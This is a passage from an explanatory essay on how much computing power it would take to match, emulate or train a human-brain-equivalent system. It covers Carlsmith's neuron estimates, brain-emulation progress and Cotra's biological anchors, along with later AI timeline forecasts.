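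Carlsmith points out a gap in this argument. The argument compares the branches with a model that processes every input at every time step, whereas his low estimates count only the spikes that arrive. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives an average of one spike per millisecond. If the computer also had to update 100 branches every millisecond, the work could easily grow a hundredfold. Carlsmith regards dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in modelling how neurons fire, and the limited evidence supports that. If the high figure were correct, doing a brain's work would take two million H100s running at their peak, about a tenth of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

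### Glia and chemical signals

The brain has about as many other cells as neurons. Many of these are glia. Researchers long thought glia only supported neurons, but glia may also process information. Neurons also release substances, such as small proteins and nitric oxide, that spread through nearby tissue and affect many cells at once.

Carlsmith accepts that these signals may matter but doubts they would add much computing. Compared with spikes, they are slower, less precisely aimed, less common or less clearly connected to what the brain does. Some chemical signals take seconds or longer because the molecules have to diffuse. Updating 85 billion non-neuronal cells once a second, with a generous 10,000 FLOP for each, would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That would double his central estimate but leave it well inside the range.

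However, a process can be essential even if simulating it takes little computing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to copy brains in computers and treats the importance of glia and chemical signals as an open question. Many of these signals are peptides, a class of small proteins. Other researchers have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, and sensors exist for only a few. A model that left out an important peptide could behave wrongly no matter how fast it ran.

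### Memory and communication between chips

Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that a computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy. This is a large assumption for a model that stores every synapse. At one byte per synapse, the weights take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights would take between 1,250 and 12,500 chips and cost $2,500 to $25,000 an hour, even if two or three chips could do the arithmetic. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the simplified neuron model in the table above, met this problem in his own brain simulation. He didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory that his synaptic weights required, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

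Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes for each of its roughly 70 million neurons, or about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes in total. One NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough for this but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least four to seven chips. With the same figures per neuron, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need 30 to 350 H100s running at peak speed for the arithmetic, and 16,000 to 32,000 to hold the data. The actual gap between the chips needed for arithmetic and for memory may differ, because human and mouse neurons have different numbers of synapses.

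Splitting a brain simulation across thousands of chips also means the chips must exchange data, because one neuron's spike may have to reach thousands of other neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

This objection is much stronger against copying a brain than against matching its abilities. Llama has about 1/250 as many parameters as the lowest count of the brain's synapses, yet it can hold a convincing short conversation. A machine with a different design might do the rest of the brain's work with far less memory than one byte per synapse, but nobody has built one, so we don't know how much it would need.

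### Simulating a brain directly

A sufficiently detailed copy of a brain would already have the original's skills, so it would not need training. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which has to produce the same outputs as the brain by any means, from emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might simulate the writer's style very well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.

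Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 how much computing an emulation would take at different levels of detail. Their figures appear in Carlsmith's review:

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | H100s at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Chemical reactions in the cells | 10²⁵ | 10 billion |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 1 trillion |
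| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10²⁸ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants expected the necessary level to lie between individual spikes and chemical reactions. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could together perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, so the computing needed in that range runs from the capacity of one large data centre to several hundred times that total. The figures are rough. Carlsmith notes that the figure for spiking neurons does not match the source's own method, which multiplies 10¹⁵ components by 10 FLOP and 1,000 time steps a second to give 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

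Even the spiking model requires a thousand times as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate, mainly because it updates every synapse at every time step. Carlsmith counts work at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which by his figures happens once every one to ten seconds.

### How far simulations have got

The smallest nervous systems are the clearest evidence that speed is not the main obstacle. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even if each neuron needed a network as large as Beniaguev's, simulating all 302 would take 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 1 per cent of an H100's peak. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith found that nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models that included the worm's body and surroundings could reproduce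 some basic behaviours.

An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, which a single graphics chip can simulate. One model based on the fly's complete wiring made 164 predictions about experiments, of which 91 per cent were correct, and reproduced known feeding and grooming behaviour. Nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron at its normal background level of activity. A model of a young zebrafish has controlled a physical robot, which held its position in moving water by sight alone. The model represented groups of neurons by their average firing rates, so it was much simpler than the fish's brain.

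Detailed models of the mammal brain cover only pieces of it. The Blue Brain Project's largest recent model represents 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The project had no wiring map of that tissue, so its software placed neurons of 60 shapes at measured densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the number of synapses matched measurements. The model's activity resembled recordings from live animals, but quite different settings might have produced the same activity. The Allen Institute built a smaller model of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simple ones, and adjusted its connections until the firing matched recordings from mice.

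Other groups have used large clusters of graphics chips to simulate networks of simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain. These simulations tested whether the hardware could handle networks of that size. They could not reproduce the wiring of a human brain, because nobody has mapped it.

### The missing measurements

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each branch from one slice to the next. Software does most of the tracing, but people must correct its mistakes. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole, and contains 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked just over 1,700 of its output fibres. A human sample of the same size is 0.00007 per cent of a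 brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. These are probably underestimates at today's prices, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least 2 billion terabytes.

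A complete wiring map would still leave out much of what a simulation needs. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect but reveal little about the chemicals they use, the strength of their synapses or the conditions under which they fire. Researchers have to record living brains to learn these things. The largest recordings follow about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, around 1 per cent of the mouse's brain, but take only two readings a second, too few to catch individual spikes. Electrodes catch spikes, but only from a few thousand neurons at once. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while telling each cell apart, and very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same animal.

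Recordings alone may not determine the right settings either. Carlsmith describes a study of a three-neuron circuit from the crustacean stomach, in which researchers simulated more than 20 million versions with different cell properties and synaptic strengths. Very different versions produced almost the same rhythm. Many settings will therefore work for a machine that only needs the same abilities, but a copy of a particular brain could match the observed activity and still respond differently to a situation that nobody recorded. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by switching chosen neurons on or off and measuring what changes, but in mammals they can do this for only a small part of the brain at a time.

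Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and flies, because researchers could measure wiring, chemistry and activity in the same individual animal. A model trained on these measurements might learn to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure and molecules. Researchers could then apply it to wiring maps of larger brains, whose activity they can't record in full. Nobody has shown that such predictions work, even within one small species. The group estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

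## How much training a full cognitive model might need

Estimates of the training compute for a full cognitive model range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The lowest figure is the computing one human brain does between birth and adulthood, and the highest is the computing all animal brains have done since neurons evolved. Developers have trained language models with hundreds of times the lowest figure, but none of them has the full range of human abilities. How much more compute a full cognitive model would need depends on how efficiently machines can learn, what they learn from, and whether developers can build language and physical skill separately.

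### Six biological anchors

The range comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which estimated how much compute it would take to train a single "transformative" model with 2020 methods. A transformative model need not be a full cognitive model, because an automated scientist without a body could transform the economy. But Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and a full cognitive model would too.

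The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the brain's speed and allowed about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation that all animal brains performed in an average second. She assumed that the typical ancestor had a brain like a roundworm's, performing 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

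Cotra's three neural-network anchors start from a model that does ten times as much computing per second as a brain. Its training compute is

C = F × H × K × N^0.8

F is the model's computing per subjective second, the time a person would need to take in the same data. N is the number of parameters, and K × N^0.8 is the number of training examples. H is the horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A language model can get this feedback from the next token, but someone training a model to run a company might have to wait a year. With F = 10¹⁶, N = 3 × 10¹⁴, K = 1,700 and a horizon of one year, the formula gives

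10¹⁶ × (3.2 × 10⁷) × (6.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

Cotra's own median for long horizons is 10³⁸. She takes her medians from whole probability distributions, and her median for short horizons is about one-twentieth of what the formula gives with single values.

The genome anchor uses the same formula, but with 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, a much smaller search than one among all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. If they could, a model that learned new video games as fast as people do would have cost only two or three million dollars to train, but nobody had made one.

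| Anchor | Main assumption | Median (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Machines learn about a thousandth as efficiently as a child, or somewhat worse | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes is enough | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Only a genome's worth of parameters needs feedback over years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
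| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Researchers search no better than natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. Cotra considered the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her illustrations, a fixed share of the training examples goes to skills that play out within a second, the same share of the rest goes to the next timescale, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering that share from 80 to 20 per cent raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which multiplies the training compute by about 150,000.

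### Why a lifetime of computing has not been enough

At Meta's 2024 efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million. Training GPT-4.5 took roughly 200 times as much compute (estimates range from about 60 to 570 times), but the model still can't do everything a person can. Matching the amount of arithmetic a brain does is therefore not enough with current methods and mostly text data.

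Cotra expected this, so the median in her table is 10,000 times the lifetime figure. She multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000 to allow for inefficient learning, then raised it further because companies in 2020 could already afford runs well above 10²³ FLOP and would have made a transformative model if that were enough. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are more direct evidence than this argument about what companies would have done, because their developers did train at that scale.

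The brain may do more computing than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For a lifetime to match 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the brain would have to perform 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, twice the top of the range that Carlsmith got from counting the brain's signals. If every neuron needed a network as large as Beniaguev's, a lifetime would come to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than any training run, but the evidence for that figure is weak.

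The calculation also leaves out evolution, which prepared the brain to learn. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language. But the genome is too small to hold much detailed knowledge. It contains 6 billion bits, about a thousandth as many as Llama-3.1-405B's parameters take up, and many of them must describe how to build a body. Evolution more likely supplied a good learning method. If researchers found an equally good one, the final training run might need little more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but finding that method could take far more compute.

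The evolution anchor is one estimate of how much computing that search would take, and researchers should be able to do it with less. Natural selection used far larger populations than the search required, and luck often decided which animals survived. Cotra also points out that training AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took less computing than animal brains did in one second of evolution. But the anchor includes only the computing done by brains, and repeating evolution in a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in.

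Inefficient learning is the best-supported explanation. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of text, and AlphaStar on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players usually train for a few years. Cotra doubted that anyone could write a learning rule as efficient as a person's. She thought developers would instead need meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model that has its own, better way of learning. She estimated that training a model to master an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of Llama's total. In January 2026, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that AI without special training still could not play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, but probably would by the end of the year.

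### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children learn to talk from fewer than 100 million words. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, uses that figure as its limit. Llama was trained on about 12 trillion words, 120,000 times that limit. The winning models in the first competition, in 2023, stayed within the limit, yet they outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the organisers' tests, which covered grammar and fairly simple language tasks. Nobody has shown that a model trained on so little text could pass a text-based Turing test, which also requires knowledge of the world.

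A child learns language from few words but may do a lot of computing for each one. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by the age of thirteen, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for each word the child has heard. Llama's training took about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per word, less than a thousandth as much. The comparison is loose because most of the child's computing went on seeing, moving and other tasks. Still, it suggests that a model could learn more from each word by doing more computing on it. The results of the second BabyLM competition, in 2024, support this, because entries trained with more compute tended to score higher even though the amount of text was limited.

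Readers of Cotra's 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* disagreed about what this means for model size. One suggested that brains are large because experience is hard for an animal to get, since it can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. On this view, a machine with plenty of data could match a person using a much smaller network. Another replied that a large network learns faster from the same new data, and that general intelligence depends on fast learning. Both could be right, because a small model might do well in familiar conversation but badly at a new job.

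Words are also a tiny part of what a child takes in. The second reader estimated that the senses deliver about a million bits a second, or 10¹⁵ bits over 32 years, compared with about 10¹⁰ bits of language. Llama's training text comes to 3 × 10¹⁴ bits at a generous 20 bits per token. By this measure, a person receives more data than a language model and is not an especially efficient learner.

But raw bit counts exaggerate the value of sight, because one moment usually looks much like the last. The same reader accepted that there is a limit to how much language can depend on sight and hearing, since Helen Keller learned it despite becoming deaf and blind as a small child. Keller still had touch and could move about, so her case doesn't show that words alone would have been enough. The 2024 BabyLM competition also let entrants train on pictures with text, and none of those entries beat the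 organisers' baseline models. However, captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's experience, because a child chooses what to look at, handles it and sees what happens.

### Whether language needs a body

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) presents Harnad's best-known argument for a body. Someone who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese can look up one symbol after another without learning what any of them means. Harnad argued that at least some words must be connected directly to the things they name, through the ability to recognise and handle those things. Speakers can then use these words to define others.

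He therefore thought that engineers can't finish a language system and a robot separately and join them later. He called the hope that the two would meet in the middle "hopelessly modular", because the skills that connect words to things would have to be part of the language system from the start.

Llama-3.1-405B is the clearest evidence against Harnad, since it learned from text alone and passed a fifteen-minute test. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad acknowledged that ChatGPT's abilities had surprised him, although he denied that it understood what it wrote. The people who wrote the training text had bodies, and their descriptions preserve much of what they learned through them. The test doesn't refute his claim about a lifetime of correspondence, but a text-only model can evidently go much further than the dictionary argument suggests.

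The evidence from robots is mixed. Developers now train a model on text and pictures first and add movement afterwards, which is roughly the approach Harnad thought would fail. Apple's trials suggest that knowledge from text and pictures can guide a robot arm, but Physical Intelligence's Olympics tasks also required broad robot training. Language seems to supply goals, plans and knowledge of objects, while fine control requires physical data. This partial modularity fits the evidence better than full modularity or none.

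If the two abilities can be trained separately, the total compute needed is the sum of the two training runs. Even the largest robot-specific training run that Epoch AI found would add less than 1 per cent to Llama's total. A machine trained this way still could not cook dinner, so the sum is a minimum for a full cognitive model.

If they can't, the model must also learn from sensory experience, and the compute it needs depends on how efficiently it learns. At 22 tokens per second of video, thirteen years of waking life come to about 6 billion tokens, and a model of Llama's size could process them with only 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. But Llama needed 120,000 times as many words as a child encounters. If the model needed the same multiple of a child's visual experience, it would have to process 7 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

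| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A machine learns as efficiently as a brain | 10²⁴ |
| Language and movement trained separately, at current scales | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 120,000 childhoods of video, with a model of Llama's size | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| The same video, with one parameter for every 20 tokens | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Feedback takes months or years (Cotra's long horizon, 2020 methods) | 10³⁸ |

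The two video figures are illustrations, because nobody knows how many childhoods of video a model would need. The number of tokens to count for each second of video is also uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction. The lower figure is slightly above the guesses for the largest runs of 2026, and the higher one equals the run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Sensory training would therefore require much more compute, but it might still be feasible.

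### Is more scale enough?

People who think so can point to progress since 2020. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) found that Cotra's forecast was right about the importance of compute but badly underestimated improvements in training methods. She assumed that efficiency rose about 30 per cent a year, based largely on a study of image recognition. The review uses Epoch AI's estimate that it triples each year. Actual compute has also grown 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute, which counts better methods as extra FLOP, has grown 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold.

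If training methods became three times as efficient each year for five years, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is twelve times the median for the lifetime anchor, so an optimistic reading of that anchor has proved wrong. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest run would reach the short-horizon median in mid-2027, the medium-horizon median in autumn 2030 and the long-horizon median in early 2034. Growth that fast is unlikely to last until 2034, given the cost of chips. The threefold figure also measures only how much less compute new methods need to reproduce existing abilities, while a full cognitive model requires some abilities that no model has.

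Cotra's horizon is the delay before useful feedback during training, whereas METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task would take a person. Astral Codex Ten mixes up the two when it considers the short-horizon anchor already ruled out because models can do tasks that take people hours and still aren't human-level. Language models learned mainly by predicting the next token, yet METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 completes about half of software tasks that take an expert around 12 hours. That suggests skills learned from quick feedback can carry over to long tasks, which favours the lower anchors.

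In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, gives another reason to expect shorter horizons. A one-hour job such as fixing a bug is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project breaks up fairly easily. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, they might be able to work on projects of any length. She doubts this would work completely, since people on a large project also rely on a shared sense of its purpose that they never write down. All this evidence comes from software, where a program can check the result, so we can infer little from it about learning to work in a kitchen or maintain a friendship.

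Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks used in image recognition, thinks predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence at any scale. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that learns a model of the physical world, largely by watching, and uses it to plan. The system would predict the important features of what happens next instead of every visual detail. He has also argued that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text.

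LeCun's position is more convincing for physical skill than for conversation, where text prediction has worked better than many critics expected. His position is also hard to turn into a compute figure, because a method that ignored irrelevant detail might need less computing per hour of video, but there is far more video than text to learn from.

A more practical argument for new methods comes from office work. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his own production work. In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he wrote that it was hard to get humanlike labour from the models even on short, self-contained tasks such as tidying transcripts, and concluded that they lacked some fundamental abilities. Models have improved since then, but if they lack the ability to learn on the job, more pre-training might not supply it. Cotra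 thought this ability would require meta-learning.

### Do the anchors tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he didn't trust the anchors, and he expected new ideas whose effect couldn't be modelled as a steady gain in efficiency. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but people could by 1920. The evolution anchor is especially open to this objection, because nobody knows how evolution's path relates to the one human researchers will take.

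A common reply is that the anchors were only meant to set a limit. In a summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI describes training one huge model as an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI. An estimate for that route can therefore serve as a soft upper bound, since researchers may find one that needs less compute. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, adds on his blog Cold Takes that some of the conclusions don't depend on the details. For example, if models kept growing and improving at the rates Cotra estimated, even some of her most extreme amounts of compute would probably become affordable this century.

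According to Astral Codex Ten, no new idea had broken the trends by February 2026 in the way Yudkowsky seemed to expect, although models that reason before answering were an important change. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, whether through current methods or better ones, and most forecasts have since moved in his direction. The review also reports that removing every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change Cotra's forecast, so the result depended mostly on the growth rates.

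The anchors are more useful for forecasting dates than for estimating how much training compute a full cognitive model needs. When compute grows tenfold every year, a thousandfold error in the compute estimate moves the forecast date by only three years.

### Later forecasts

According to Epoch AI, Cotra's 2020 model put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. Two years later, she raised her estimate to 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Cotra cited faster progress than expected, a greater chance that short-horizon training would be enough, and a lower bar for what counts as transformative.

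Tom Davidson reran the calculation in 2023, allowing for AI speeding up its own development, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Recent forecasts rely less on comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original model used METR's measurements of task length to set the effective compute needed for this milestone. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasting from task length avoids the biological assumptions, but coding is a small part of a full cognitive model, and METR's software tasks don't measure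 physical skill.

Such forecasts go out of date quickly, as Planned Obsolescence shows. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest task length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but within weeks she was guessing more than 100 hours. She kept her 10 per cent chance that AI would be doing all AI research by then. She had given only a 2.5 per cent chance to AI systems that could survive without people and maintain their own hardware, which would require reliable physical work as well as intelligence. She thought the most likely route to this was for AI to exceed the best human experts first and then work out how to run industry with existing machines, including the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots already manufactured.
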